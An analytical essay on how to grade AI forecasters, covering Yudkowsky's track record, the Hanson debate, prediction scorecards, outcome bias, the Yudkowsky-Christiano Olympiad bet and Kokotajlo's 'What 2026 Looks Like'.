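Only the first two of Garfinkel's examples are forecasts that had clearly failed by 2022. The next three depend on whether the reader agrees with Garfinkel about AI, and the last is a complaint about Yudkowsky's attitude. A commenter pointed out that both clear failures came from the same early part of Yudkowsky's career, so they can't support the claim that he was overconfident at every stage. Garfinkel had planned to make that claim but dropped it when he realised he couldn't show the examples were typical.

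Yudkowsky's defenders compared the nanotechnology essay to a silly high school essay. Garfinkel replied that few people that age conclude that a technology will probably kill everyone within about a decade and then spend years working to prevent it. The prediction also looks a lot like Yudkowsky's current one about AI. Bensinger agreed that Yudkowsky's behavior was unusual but thought it reflected well on him, since most people with alarming beliefs do nothing about them.

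Yudkowsky has disavowed his work from before 2003, and the 2001 forecast described its dates as only a guess that depended heavily on funding. He has also mocked his 1999 dates in a fictional dialogue about AI timelines, which weakens Garfinkel's sixth example. A forecast from 1999 should surely count for less than one from 2019, but the same discount has to apply to successes. Yudkowsky was already convinced in 1999 that AI would transform the world, and anyone who ignores his errors from that period should give him less credit for that insight. The discount matters less for his worry about misaligned AI, which came mostly later.

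The selection of examples is a bigger problem. Six misses could come from someone who made six predictions and got them all wrong, or from someone who made sixty and got 90% right. A list of misses can refute the claim that a person is nearly always right about technology, but it can't be used to calculate an error rate. Adding the well-known successes doesn't fix this, because Yudkowsky and his admirers selected those too. Garfinkel's list of misses was also incomplete, because it left out Yudkowsky's wrong prediction that physicists were mistaken about the Higgs boson, which Christiano has brought up and which is in a public registry of bets.

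A fair count would also need a comparison group. One commenter thought Yudkowsky had been the best person to listen to about AI risk from roughly 2004 to 2014, but agreed that he was overconfident. Both could be true if hardly anyone else was making predictions on the subject.

Garfinkel later conceded that he hadn't done enough in the post to support its main conclusion about how much to defer, and said he might remove the coherence example. He stood by his view that Yudkowsky tends towards dramatic, overconfident predictions. He also rightly noted that being too confident is one way to be early to an idea. Someone who takes up an idea before there is much evidence for it may have more foresight than other people, or may simply need less evidence to be convinced. People who resisted the idea and later accepted it have at least shown that they can change their minds.

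### Who won the Hanson debate?

The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky is the best test of whether anyone can score a big-picture argument afterwards. They argued in blog posts in late 2008 and on stage in June 2011, according to LessWrong's guide to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky's main claim was that AI would at some point go "FOOM". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him describing this as one AI becoming far smarter than anything else around, over weeks or hours rather than years.

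Garfinkel emphasized an exchange about the economy growing by twenty orders of magnitude in a week. Hanson had raised that figure, and Yudkowsky answered that it didn't sound right except perhaps at the very end, once the AI had nanotechnology. Garfinkel acknowledged this in a footnote and correctly said that even ten orders of magnitude would be an extreme prediction.

The table lists some of the claims that people cite when they argue about who did better.

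| Claim | Who made it | How it looks in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power and data are major drivers of AI progress | Hanson | Right |
| A small team with little computing power could build an AI that takes off | Yudkowsky | Nobody has done it, and leading systems need enormous computing power |
| AI will be able to use Cyc, a database of hand-entered facts, well before it can use ordinary writing | Hanson | Wrong |
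| Getting human-level AI by feeding raw data into the right mathematical design is "pure fantasy" | Hanson | Very doubtful, since large language models work roughly this way |
| One AI will race far ahead of everything else within weeks or hours | Yudkowsky | Has not happened, but he set no deadline |

A grader who gives each row one point would probably put Yudkowsky slightly ahead, because Hanson has more clear errors. Merging the two rows about how machines would learn removes most of that lead. Someone who cares mainly about the path AI took from 2008 to now can reasonably favour Hanson, because the importance of computing power has shaped the whole industry. The last row matters more than all the others combined, but nobody can score it yet. Yudkowsky could win it at any time, while Hanson can win it only after AI has gradually passed human ability.

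Graders also have to decide what the debaters meant. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* complained that Hanson would not have accepted the post's interpretation of his predictions. Neither man gave probabilities for most of these claims, so a grader has to guess how much the last eighteen years would have surprised each of them. Judging by the debate, neither man seems to have foreseen modern AI in any detail.

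A similar problem came up in the discussion of Garfinkel's post. Yudkowsky has written that the "many-worlds" interpretation of quantum mechanics is obviously correct, and a commenter offered this as another case of overconfidence. A former physicist who shares Yudkowsky's view replied that if many-worlds is true, Yudkowsky deserves more credit for being so sure. The log score would also reward his confidence in that case, but there is no agreed result to score. Even if there were, a single score couldn't show whether he had been more confident than the evidence allowed and happened to be right.

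Commenters also disagreed about whether a person's influence should count toward their track record. Garfinkel thought readers should defer to Yudkowsky just as much if he had never published anything and a freak magnetic storm had put the same ideas into their heads. A commenter replied that choosing to publish shows a belief about what is important, and that Yudkowsky deserves credit if he was right about that. That seems correct, but the credit would be for choosing a subject rather than for estimating the risk.

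### Why public scorecards disagree

Several projects now keep running records of AI predictions, which should avoid the need to dig through old blog posts. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, it graded 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects what it calls "the loudest public predictions about AI". As of September 4, 2026, it had settled five of its eleven claims and marked one as a hit.

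The gap between the 48% and 20% hit rates doesn't show that the State of AI Report's writers know more about AI than the people in the ledger, because the 20% comes from only five claims. If each of those claims had a 48% chance of coming true, independently of the others, there would still be a 21% chance of getting one hit or none.

The State of AI Report also chooses its own questions. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who publishes only predictions she considers 90% likely will be right about 90% of the time. If she switches to predictions she considers 40% likely because they are more interesting, her hit rate will fall to about 40%, even though she knows as much as before. The report says that most of its predictions are about unlikely events, such as a particular takeover collapsing, so 48% may be a good result, but readers can't tell without a probability for each prediction.

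They also grade their own predictions. They reduce the risk of cheating by never editing a prediction and by publishing a reason for each verdict, but the partial hits leave a lot of room for judgment. The overall rate is 48% if partial hits count for nothing, 57% if they count for half and 67% if they count in full. For the ten predictions made in 2025, the rate ranges from 20% to 70% depending on the same choice.

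Most of the report's misses were about timing. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the US and China. This was a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. Without a deadline, the prediction would count as a hit. The one-year limit seems right to methodical graders and is useful to readers, who often need to know when something will happen.

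Choosing the most sensational claims biases a record in the other direction. Suppose a group makes 80 modest predictions, of which 60% come true, and 20 sensational ones, of which 20% come true. The group's overall hit rate is 52%, but a ledger of only the sensational predictions will show 20%. The AI Forecast Ledger's four misses include Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Claims like these also settle first because the most aggressive forecasts have the earliest deadlines, while predictions that human-level AI is a decade away are still pending.

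The ledger's only hit is Yudkowsky's, for the Olympiad gold medal in his bet with Christiano. Marking forecasts simply as right or wrong hides the fact that he had committed himself only to a probability of at least 16%.

The choice of test also matters. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years. The ledger lists this as a miss because the number of American radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That is good evidence against Hinton's advice, but his prediction was about how well AI would read scans, not how many radiologists would have jobs. A grader who compared the accuracy of AI and radiologists might still have called it a miss.

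Vague wording usually helps the forecaster. The AI Prophecy Index (2025), which uses AI to help grade 56 predictions by Aschenbrenner, Cotra and the researcher Carl Shulman, confirmed Aschenbrenner's claim that big technology companies would reach $100 billion in annual AI revenue by mid-2026. It did so by adding up all the cloud computing revenue of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, about $270 billion, although much of that has nothing to do with AI. The claim may well be true, but this calculation doesn't prove it.

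Vagueness can also protect sceptics. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a forecast for 2026 by the AI critic Gary Marcus, who expected humanoid home robots to be "all demo and very little product". Another forecaster in the collection expected a Chinese company to show off hundreds of robots within a week of the Spring Festival gala on February 16. Marcus's forecast is harder to check because it depends on how much product counts as "very little".

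### Checking confidence before the answers arrive

The security researcher Nicholas Carlini tried to get around these problems by giving everyone the same questions. In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), he complained that people say "AIs can never reason" rather than naming a task that AI will fail, which someone could prove wrong. He wrote about 30 questions. Half asked for the probability of an event, and half asked for a range that the participant was 90% sure would contain the answer. He promised to email participants every January from 2026 to 2030 to remind them what they had predicted, which makes it harder to forget the misses.

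In 2025, before the answers were known, Carlini checked the 90% ranges and found that many were so narrow that at most half of them could be right. Suppose ten people forecast the same number. Five give a 90% range of 10 to 20, and the other five give 30 to 40. Whatever the number turns out to be, at least five of them will be wrong, whereas only about one in ten should be if their ranges are calibrated. The check shows that many of the forecasters must be overconfident, though it can't identify which ones.

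Experienced forecasters have made the same mistake. *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* looked at 16 numerical questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website. If the forecasts were well calibrated, about eight of the answers should have fallen within the middle half of the forecast range. Only two did, both on questions about how many papers researchers would publish on a topic. If the questions were independent, calibrated forecasters would do this badly only about once in 500 tries. But one surprise about AI progress can affect many answers, so the questions probably weren't independent, and the true odds are less extreme.

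The same reasoning applies to estimates of doom. According to a commenter on the Hanson debate, Hanson puts the chance below 1% and Yudkowsky puts it above 99%. If they mean the same thing by doom, one of them will get a log score worse than −6.6 bits, whatever happens. But they may not. Another commenter noted that Hanson might be content with some futures in which AIs replace humanity, and Yudkowsky would count those as doom.

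## How much one successful prediction shows

Few people in AI have a record as complete as the ones Tetlock collected. Readers usually know a forecaster for one or two successes and have to decide how much those should count. They can work this out with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, if they are willing to guess a few numbers.

Suppose that 10% of forecasters are skilled, and that everyone makes one long-shot prediction, which comes true for 30% of the skilled forecasters and 5% of the others. (These numbers are invented.) Out of 1,000 forecasters, 100 are skilled and 30 of them have a hit. Of the 900 others, 45 have one. The chance that someone with a hit is skilled is then 30 out of 75:

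$$P(\text{skilled} \mid \text{hit}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.3}{0.1 \times 0.3 + 0.9 \times 0.05} = 0.40$$

This is a large increase from 10%, but the person is still more likely to be unskilled.

As Denrell, Liu and Maslach (2022) point out in *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders*, the ratio between the two success rates matters here, not the difference. In this example the ratio is 6. If 90% of skilled forecasters and 65% of the others get an easier question right, the difference is still 25 percentage points, but a correct answer raises the chance that a forecaster is skilled only from 10% to 13%. Yudkowsky therefore had a point in asking for bold predictions, as long as skilled people are much better at making them.

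### Misses that nobody remembers

Now suppose everyone makes ten of these long-shot predictions. What readers should conclude depends on how much of the record they know.

| What the reader knows | Chance of this record if skilled | Chance if not | Chance the forecaster is skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prediction, which was a hit | 30% | 5% | 40% |
| At least one hit, number of misses unknown | 97% | 40% | 21% |
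| One hit and nine misses | 12% | 32% | 4% |
| Three hits and seven misses | 27% | 1% | 74% |

Whether a famous prediction is a reason to trust a forecaster depends on how many misses came with it. People who remember only the hit should put the chance that the forecaster is skilled at 21%. If they also know about nine misses, they should lower it to 4%, which is less than before the forecaster made any predictions, because a skilled forecaster would usually have had about three hits in ten tries.

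Some predictions also come true by luck, even when nobody hides the misses. If 100 people with no forecasting skill each make one prediction that has a 5% chance of coming true, about five will be right, and the chance that none will be is less than 1%. After a surprising event, a journalist looking for someone who predicted it will nearly always find one.

A second success is weaker evidence of skill if the first one made it easier. Denrell and colleagues give an example in which skilled people succeed 60% of the time at first and unskilled people 40%. If half of all people are skilled, one success raises the chance that someone is skilled from 50% to 60%. Success then brings money and contacts, which raise the success rate to 70% for skilled people and 59.5% for unskilled people. A second success therefore raises the chance that someone is skilled only to 64%, compared with 69% if the second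 attempt had been as hard as the first. Something similar probably happens to forecasters, since a famous one can hire researchers and talk to people inside AI companies.

An early failure can make a later success stronger evidence of skill. Suppose that after an early failure, half of skilled people succeed next time but only 5% of unskilled people do. Someone who fails and then succeeds has an 87% chance of being skilled, compared with 64% for someone who succeeds twice. Denrell and colleagues found a similar pattern in ice hockey, where players who reached the National Hockey League without an early place in Canada's junior league scored more points and earned more than players who had been in it. Hockey isn't much like forecasting, but this is some reason not to dismiss a forecaster because of one early miss.

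### Many hits from one idea

Several correct predictions count for less when they have a common cause. A forecaster who expects AI models to keep improving as companies make them bigger might predict better chatbots, higher revenue for AI companies, a shortage of chips and growing demand for electricity. If that expectation is right, most of these predictions will come true together. Many of Kokotajlo's correct predictions are connected in this way, as were Aschenbrenner's investments.

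Statisticians have a rough formula for this. If *n* predictions all have correlation *r* with one another, they contain about as much information as this number of independent predictions:

$$n_{\text{independent}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

The correlation is 0 if the outcome of one prediction says nothing about the others, and 1 if they all succeed or fail together. The formula comes from working out how much the average of *n* results varies by chance, which falls more slowly as *n* grows if the results tend to move together. For 19 hits with a correlation of 0.5, it gives

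$$\frac{19}{1 + 18 \times 0.5} = 1.9$$

so the 19 hits are worth about two independent ones. Adding more hits of the same kind hardly helps, since even a thousand of them would be worth slightly less than two.

Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for AI predictions, and the result depends heavily on it. If it were 0.1, the same 19 hits would count as about seven independent ones. The discount also applies to misses. Yudkowsky's early dates for nanotechnology and superhuman AI both seem to have come from a belief that technological progress was about to speed up enormously, so they shouldn't count as two fully separate errors.

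### Why a hit can be a bad sign

All of these calculations assume that skilled forecasters are more likely than others to get a long shot right. Jerker Denrell of Warwick Business School and Christina Fang of New York University argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that skilled forecasters can be less likely to do so. Extreme outcomes are rare, so someone who uses all the available information will hardly ever predict one. Someone who overreacts to promising signs will predict them often, and some of those predictions will come true.

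In an invented example of this mechanism, the outcome is a number drawn from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve that averages 0 and is above 2 only about 2% of the time. Forecasters see only a signal in advance, which is the outcome plus a random error that varies as much as the outcome does. Half of the signal's variation is therefore noise, and the most accurate forecast is half the signal. A rational forecaster makes that forecast, while an overreacting forecaster predicts the full signal.

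Suppose the outcome is 2.5. The overreacting forecaster predicts a value above 2 if the signal is above 2, which happens 69% of the time. The rational forecaster does so only if the signal is above 4, which happens 7% of the time. The overreacting forecaster is therefore ten times as likely to have made the impressive prediction, although both saw the same signal. But over all outcomes, the overreacting forecaster's mean squared error (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome) is twice as large.

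If these were the only two kinds of forecaster and they were equally common, a reader who heard about such a hit should lower the probability that the forecaster was the rational kind from 50% to 9%. But some bold forecasters do know more, so the last column of the table adds a rational forecaster whose signal typically contains half as much error and who therefore relies on it more.

| | Overreacting | Rational, same signal | Rational, better signal |
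|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of predicting above 2 if the outcome is 2.5 | 69% | 7% | 50% |
| Predictions above 2 in 10,000 forecasts | 786 | 23 | 127 |
| Number of those followed by an outcome above 2 | 145 | 14 | 91 |
| Mean squared error | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

One successful prediction is weak evidence of whether a forecaster was overreacting or had better information, because both kinds of forecaster often make one. False alarms are much more informative. In 10,000 forecasts, the overreacting forecaster wrongly predicts an extreme outcome about 640 times, and the well-informed one only 36 times.

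Grading forecasts only on extreme outcomes makes the problem worse. In the example, the overreacting forecaster is more accurate on average than the rational forecaster with the same signal whenever the outcome is more than about 1.7 away from zero. A grader who considered only those outcomes would wrongly rank the overreacting forecaster higher. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2017), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, warn that this kind of grading is bound to discredit skilled forecasters when the data are noisy. If people grade forecasts only after a catastrophe, forecasters benefit from predicting catastrophe every time.

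Forecasters can also suffer for failing to predict a disaster. Italian courts convicted scientists over reassuring statements they had made before the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila. According to *Forecaster's Dilemma*, the Supreme Court acquitted them in November 2015 but upheld a two-year sentence for the deputy head of the civil protection department.

### What happened to the bold economists

Denrell and Fang tested their argument on economists' forecasts of interest rates and inflation in the Wall Street Journal's survey. According to a hostile review on the investment blog Daily Speculations, they used forecasts from mid-2002 to mid-2005 and treated an outcome as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average prediction. Economists who correctly forecast extreme outcomes more often tended to have larger average errors (a correlation of 0.53).

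The economist who correctly predicted more extreme outcomes than any other, six, had the worst overall record. His forecasts were off by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others, Denrell (2013) said in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, an interview with Harvard Business Review. In two laboratory experiments, the people who made wild but successful bets also did worst on average.

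Denrell also described Sung Won Sohn, whose forecast was the closest in the last period of the data and who was one of the few to correctly expect high inflation. Sohn credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans, which suggested to him that people had plenty of money to spend. In the two previous periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

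According to the review, three years of old data was too little, and anyone who makes many extreme forecasts will naturally have both more extreme hits and larger errors. The second objection is true, but it is more or less what Denrell and Fang were claiming. The first is more serious, because three years of quarterly forecasts contain few separate surprises, and an unexpected rise in inflation affects all 55 economists at once. A correlation of 0.53 also accounts for only about 28% of the variation in average error, so some people with extreme hits may have been good forecasters.

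Denrell said he used these economists because they had no incentive to make optimistic predictions. That may be true, but the survey ranked them, and coming first brought attention. An economist who wanted to come first could reasonably have made an unusual forecast without believing it. This would make the bold forecasters' private judgment look worse than it was.

In the interview, Denrell said that successful bold predictions "don't signal the competence of the predictor at all", and that even two of them are more likely to be a fluke. This is too strong as a general rule, because what a successful bold prediction shows depends on how many bold forecasters are overreacting and how many have better information. Fang made a more defensible claim in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, warning that people who don't understand the problem may end up giving forecaster of the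 year awards to "a procession of cranks".

### When the cautious forecasters are wrong

The argument holds only if extreme outcomes are about as rare as cautious forecasters think. If outcomes in the invented example actually vary twice as much as the cautious forecaster believes, halving the signal gives a mean squared error of 1.25, while repeating it still gives 1.0. The forecaster who seemed to overreact is then more accurate, and the cautious one is relying on an outdated idea of what is normal.

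AI progress has repeatedly beaten cautious forecasts, including those of tournament participants who thought an Olympiad gold medal by 2025 was unlikely. The Metaculus forecasters whose ranges were too narrow also underestimated how often surprises would occur. Someone who predicted this fast progress was not necessarily just lucky. They may have looked at the rate of improvement and seen no reason for it to stop, while others guessed from how slowly technology usually changes.

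A forecaster who had a better idea than others of what was normal deserves credit for it. But the many surprises of recent years are linked, so they may amount to only a few independent pieces of evidence that progress is faster than people expected. A forecaster who always predicts faster progress than the consensus will look excellent while the consensus is too low. The same habit will produce false alarms once the consensus catches up, and readers can't tell from the earlier correct predictions when it has.

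The quality of the information also matters. Suppose the variance of the signal's error is only a tenth of the outcome's variance. The rational forecaster then uses 91% of the signal. When the outcome is 2.5, this forecaster will have predicted above 2 about 83% of the time, compared with 94% for the overreacting forecaster. The difference is now so small that a bold hit is not much of a warning sign. Forecasts of next year's chip sales may be closer to this case, because companies announce their orders and building plans in advance, but forecasts of whether an AI will one day take over the world are surely further from it.

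Cautious forecasters can't easily use the past to judge catastrophic risk. In a 2021 discussion with Christiano and Cotra, Yudkowsky said he expected advanced AI to be a disaster largely because he expected it to be different from earlier technologies. If he is right about that difference, the rarity of past catastrophes and the fact that humans have never gone extinct give little reason to treat predictions of extinction as overreactions. A correct forecast about chatbots doesn't settle whether advanced AI will be a disaster either.

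### Why people mistake luck for judgment

Even people who understand all this find it hard to ignore the outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate the thinking behind medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average if the operation succeeded and −0.05 if it failed, although the physician had the same information either way.

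Across the matched cases, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70 points. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count, and seven said no. Those seven still gave higher ratings to decisions that turned out well.

Students might have suspected that the physician in the medical cases knew something more, so another experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. A man could choose between $200 and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice of the gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They rated his choice of the safe $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Cautious forecasters face the same problem when something they sensibly called unlikely happens. Denrell gives the example of people who doubted that Elvis or the Beatles would succeed, probably with good reason at the time.

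The experiment closest to the question of whom to trust involved 111 students in a class on decision-making. Each imagined that another student was choosing between two decks of cards for both of them. A red card would win them $20 each, and a black card would win nothing. One deck was half red and half black, and the other was a "mystery deck" with an unknown mixture. After the other student had chosen twice, the participants said how much they would pay, or would need to be paid, to let the same student choose again.

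| Other student's choices | Result both times | More willing to let the student choose | Less willing | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mystery deck, then ordinary | Won | 13 | 1 | 15 |
| Mystery deck, then ordinary | Lost | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| Ordinary deck, then mystery | Won | 5 | 0 | 22 |
| Ordinary deck, then mystery | Lost | 2 | 8 | 16 |

When the other student started with the mystery deck and lost, switching to the ordinary deck was sensible, because the losing black card suggested that the mystery deck contained more black cards. A student who won with the mystery deck had a reason to stay with it but switched anyway. The losing student made better decisions, but participants trusted the winning student more. About 60% of participants didn't change their minds, so the bias is common but far from universal.

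When Baron and Hershey asked people to predict a physician's future competence, a good outcome raised the prediction by only about 3 points on a 100-point scale. But participants saw both the good and the bad version of each case and could remember their earlier answers, whereas a reader deciding whether to trust an AI forecaster sees only the outcome that occurred.

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart operation experiment online with 692 people, showing each person only one version. Ratings for success and failure differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment. Among people who said outcomes should not count, the difference was still 0.64, though with a wide margin of error.

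Baron and Hershey noted that outcomes are sometimes relevant. If a reader doesn't know what a forecaster knew, a success is some evidence that the forecaster knew something useful, which is why the calculation with Bayes' rule gave 40% rather than 10%. The mistake is to give the outcome too much weight, or to keep counting it after seeing all of the forecaster's reasons. Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky and Christiano have all published long explanations of their views, and readers who have studied them should rely less on the successful predictions than readers who haven't.

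Warning people about selected examples may not help much. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) showed people successful companies whose founders had all dropped out of college, or had all graduated, and then asked them to bet on a new company. The examples affected people's bets even though people recognised that the examples were biased.

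Forecasters can also mistake their own luck for skill. Chicago Booth describes experiments in which people who had correctly guessed random events tended to credit skill, made riskier bets afterwards and thought they could help others repeat their success. People who knew more about probability were more pessimistic overall, but early luck influenced them just as much.

### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano made their Olympiad forecasts in 2021, after failing to agree about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. According to a commenter on their discussion, Yudkowsky kept saying that the win should have surprised anyone with Christiano's view of smooth progress, while Christiano denied this and asked for predictions about what would happen next.

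Christiano argued that Go programs had improved steadily from 1980 to 2015 and that few people had worked on them, so a company that invested heavily could get ahead quickly. He first put DeepMind's later system, AlphaZero, about five or six years ahead of the trend. After rechecking the numbers he raised this to about ten, which he conceded was a lot more. Yudkowsky worried that someone had chosen the measure of progress afterwards to make the trend look smooth, and Christiano replied that the graph dated from 2014. Since neither man had given a probability before the match, nobody can calculate how much credit either should get for the result.

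The Olympiad forecasts avoided this problem because both men gave numbers. Under the terms in Christiano's post, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the AI had to be built before the competition and keep to its time limits, and it had four chances, from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had noticed that the IMO Grand Challenge, an existing contest to build an AI that could win gold, required the AI to be open source, and said that his "at least 16%" referred only to technical ability. A silver or bronze medal would earn Yudkowsky nothing, since Christiano thought those much more likely, at perhaps 20%.

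In July 2025, shortly before the results, Christiano clarified how he would judge the bet. Mantic's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* reproduces his conditions. The AI could write its proofs in a formal language or in ordinary mathematical prose, but it had to choose one proof to submit per problem and would get no partial credit. OpenAI and Google both announced systems that fully solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold.

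Yudkowsky's successful prediction is one bit of evidence, which under Bayes' rule doubles the odds that he has the better understanding of AI. Someone who had considered the two men equally likely to have it would now give Yudkowsky 67%, and someone who had started at 10% would go up to 18%. If no AI had won gold, Yudkowsky would have lost 0.13 bits, and the first person's 50% would have fallen only to 48%.

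The gain is larger than the possible loss because both men thought a gold medal unlikely. If 16% was exactly the right probability, Yudkowsky's average gain from a bet like this would be

$$0.16 \times 1 - 0.84 \times 0.13 \approx 0.05 \text{ bits}$$

so he would need about 20 such bets to expect a lead of one bit. He got it from a single bet because the less likely outcome happened. He could have earned more by being bolder. Christiano encouraged him to state a higher number in advance if he wanted more credit, and 32% would have gained him two bits for a hit but cost him 0.44 for a miss.

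Even a ratio of 2 is probably too high. Christiano originally wrote that people who had given the two men equal weight should give Yudkowsky twice as much after a win. A commenter objected that neither man had spent much effort on the question, and suggested increasing Yudkowsky's weight by about 5% instead, which would move a reader from 50% to 51%. Another commenter pointed out that the bet compared only a few hours of each man's thinking, while people wanted to know whose general view of AI was right. Christiano largely agreed and moved his sentence to a footnote.

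Christiano expected to learn more about AI than about Yudkowsky from the result. He wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. He said he would change his mind less if the AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems. This happened in 2025, when neither company's system solved problem 6.

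He had also given a 4% probability that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years. In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five human contestants managed. But Christiano's rule counted problem 3 as the hardest whenever it was about combinatorics and problem 6 was about algebra, as in 2024. AlphaProof did not solve problem 3, so its 2024 result did not count. A commenter had warned two years earlier that problems that are hard for people might not be the hard ones for machines.

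The bet is also little evidence of whether Yudkowsky predicted AI progress better than other people in the field. Christiano thought that most deep learning researchers would have given a gold medal more than 16%, which made Christiano's own forecast the unusual one, and he regretted that Yudkowsky hadn't taken the more surprising side. On a play-money prediction market that a reader set up for the question, the probability was 58% until one trader, who thought this was far too high, bet it down to 40%. Another commenter gave 30%, and could explain it only as an intuition that the problem would be easier than most people thought. That forecast scored 0.9 bits better than Yudkowsky's and 1.9 bits better than Christiano's.

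## Daniel Kokotajlo's two scenarios, graded line by line

Kokotajlo's essay *What 2026 Looks Like* contains dozens of checkable claims, whereas the Olympiad bet settled one question between two people. Hardly any of the essay's claims come with a probability.

Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021 for a workshop on stories about the future of AI. He described the course of 2022 that seemed most plausible to him, assumed it had happened, and continued in this way year by year to 2026. Several times he kept an event that seemed implausible because he couldn't think of a better one. He expected reality to diverge quickly from the story, and he challenged anyone who later held this against him to show an equally detailed story of their own written in 2021.

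In the story, companies turn language models into chatbots in 2022, and people enjoy them, although intellectuals find them shallow. By 2023 the hype is enormous, and the biggest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, which sales recover within about a year. In 2024 the US and China use export controls and tariffs to fight over chips. By 2025 AI companies care less about making models bigger than about letting them run longer before they answer. They do this with what Kokotajlo called "bureaucracies", in which several copies of a model pass work to one another. Useful AI assistants finally arrive in 2026.

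OpenAI released ChatGPT almost sixteen months after he posted the essay. Clara Collier went through it with him for the magazine Asterisk in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026) and called his predictions "frighteningly accurate". She pointed out that training costs did pass $100 million and that OpenAI's annualised revenue was above $2 billion by the end of 2023, which few people had expected in 2021.

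One of the essay's most impressive ideas was that models would write notes to themselves while working on a problem, which researchers now call chain of thought. But Kokotajlo was too pessimistic about how soon it would work. In his version of 2024, the method works much less well than people hoped, and the models get distracted and drift into gibberish. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length in this way, and it was much better than earlier models at mathematics and coding.

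He had meant to continue the story until AI either transformed the world or ended it. In a later note under the essay, he said that his median date for advanced AI had been about 2029 when he wrote it, and that AI took over in his unfinished draft for 2027. He thought many readers who expected advanced AI to be more than twenty years away had agreed with the published part without seeing where it was heading. The published essay stops just before the events that matter most for AI risk, so grading it can't test his predictions about them.

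### Thirty-five predictions in an hour

The most detailed grading so far is *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong that selects 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and scores each 0, 1 or 2 for correctness. The table uses the post's yearly counts, which don't match its printed totals of 8 partly right and 6 wrong. A commenter noticed the mismatch but also gave an incorrect overall total.

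| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Share fully right | Mean correctness (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% | 1.67 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% | 1.40 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% | 1.13 |
| All three | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% | 1.34 |

The grader reported a mean correctness of 1.43, slightly more than the counts imply, and compared it with the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's 0.82 in an earlier study of futurists by the research group Arb. The grader admitted that the comparison was unfair to Asimov, because he was predicting 36 years ahead on average and Kokotajlo only one to three. Kokotajlo's score fell by about a third between 2022 and 2024, and nobody can tell what it would be after 36 years.

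The two men's predictions also differed in difficulty. The grader used Arb's scale, which runs from 1 for something already generally known to 5 for a prediction with no trend to go on, and multiplied difficulty by correctness to get a "smartness" score. Kokotajlo averaged 3.37 and Asimov 2.50. Dividing average smartness by average correctness gives the average difficulty of the predictions that earned the points:

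$$\text{Kokotajlo: } \frac{3.37}{1.43} \approx 2.4 \qquad \text{Asimov: } \frac{2.50}{0.82} \approx 3.0$$

So Kokotajlo was right more often, but he got his points from easier predictions. On the difficulty scale, 2 means experts already agreed and 3 means speculative but on trend. Every prediction he got completely wrong had a difficulty of at least 3. Hindsight bias may have lowered these ratings, because in 2025 it was hard to remember how strange a paid chatbot had seemed four years earlier. Different people also rated each man's predictions, and they may have used the scale differently.

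The grader spent about an hour on all 35 predictions, or less than two minutes each, and relied mostly on intuition. Some of the predictions were very vague, such as "the hype is building". The grader changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo. Lifland did not carefully check all the scores or endorse them all.

Kokotajlo predicted that companies would not train anything substantially bigger in 2024. The grader listed this among Kokotajlo's three most impressive predictions, but Collier counted it as wrong because some companies did train bigger models, and Kokotajlo accepted this. Another of the three was that the largest training run would use about 5 × 10²⁵ computing operations. The grader first checked this against a model that used about a fourteenth as much, until a commenter suggested xAI's Grok 2, which used 3 × 10²⁵.

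The grader also used an AI model, o3-mini, to score the predictions. Its correctness scores differed from the grader's by 0.75 points on average, which is a lot on a scale from 0 to 2. The model couldn't search the web and had no information from after October 2023, so it was probably a less reliable scorer than a second person would have been.

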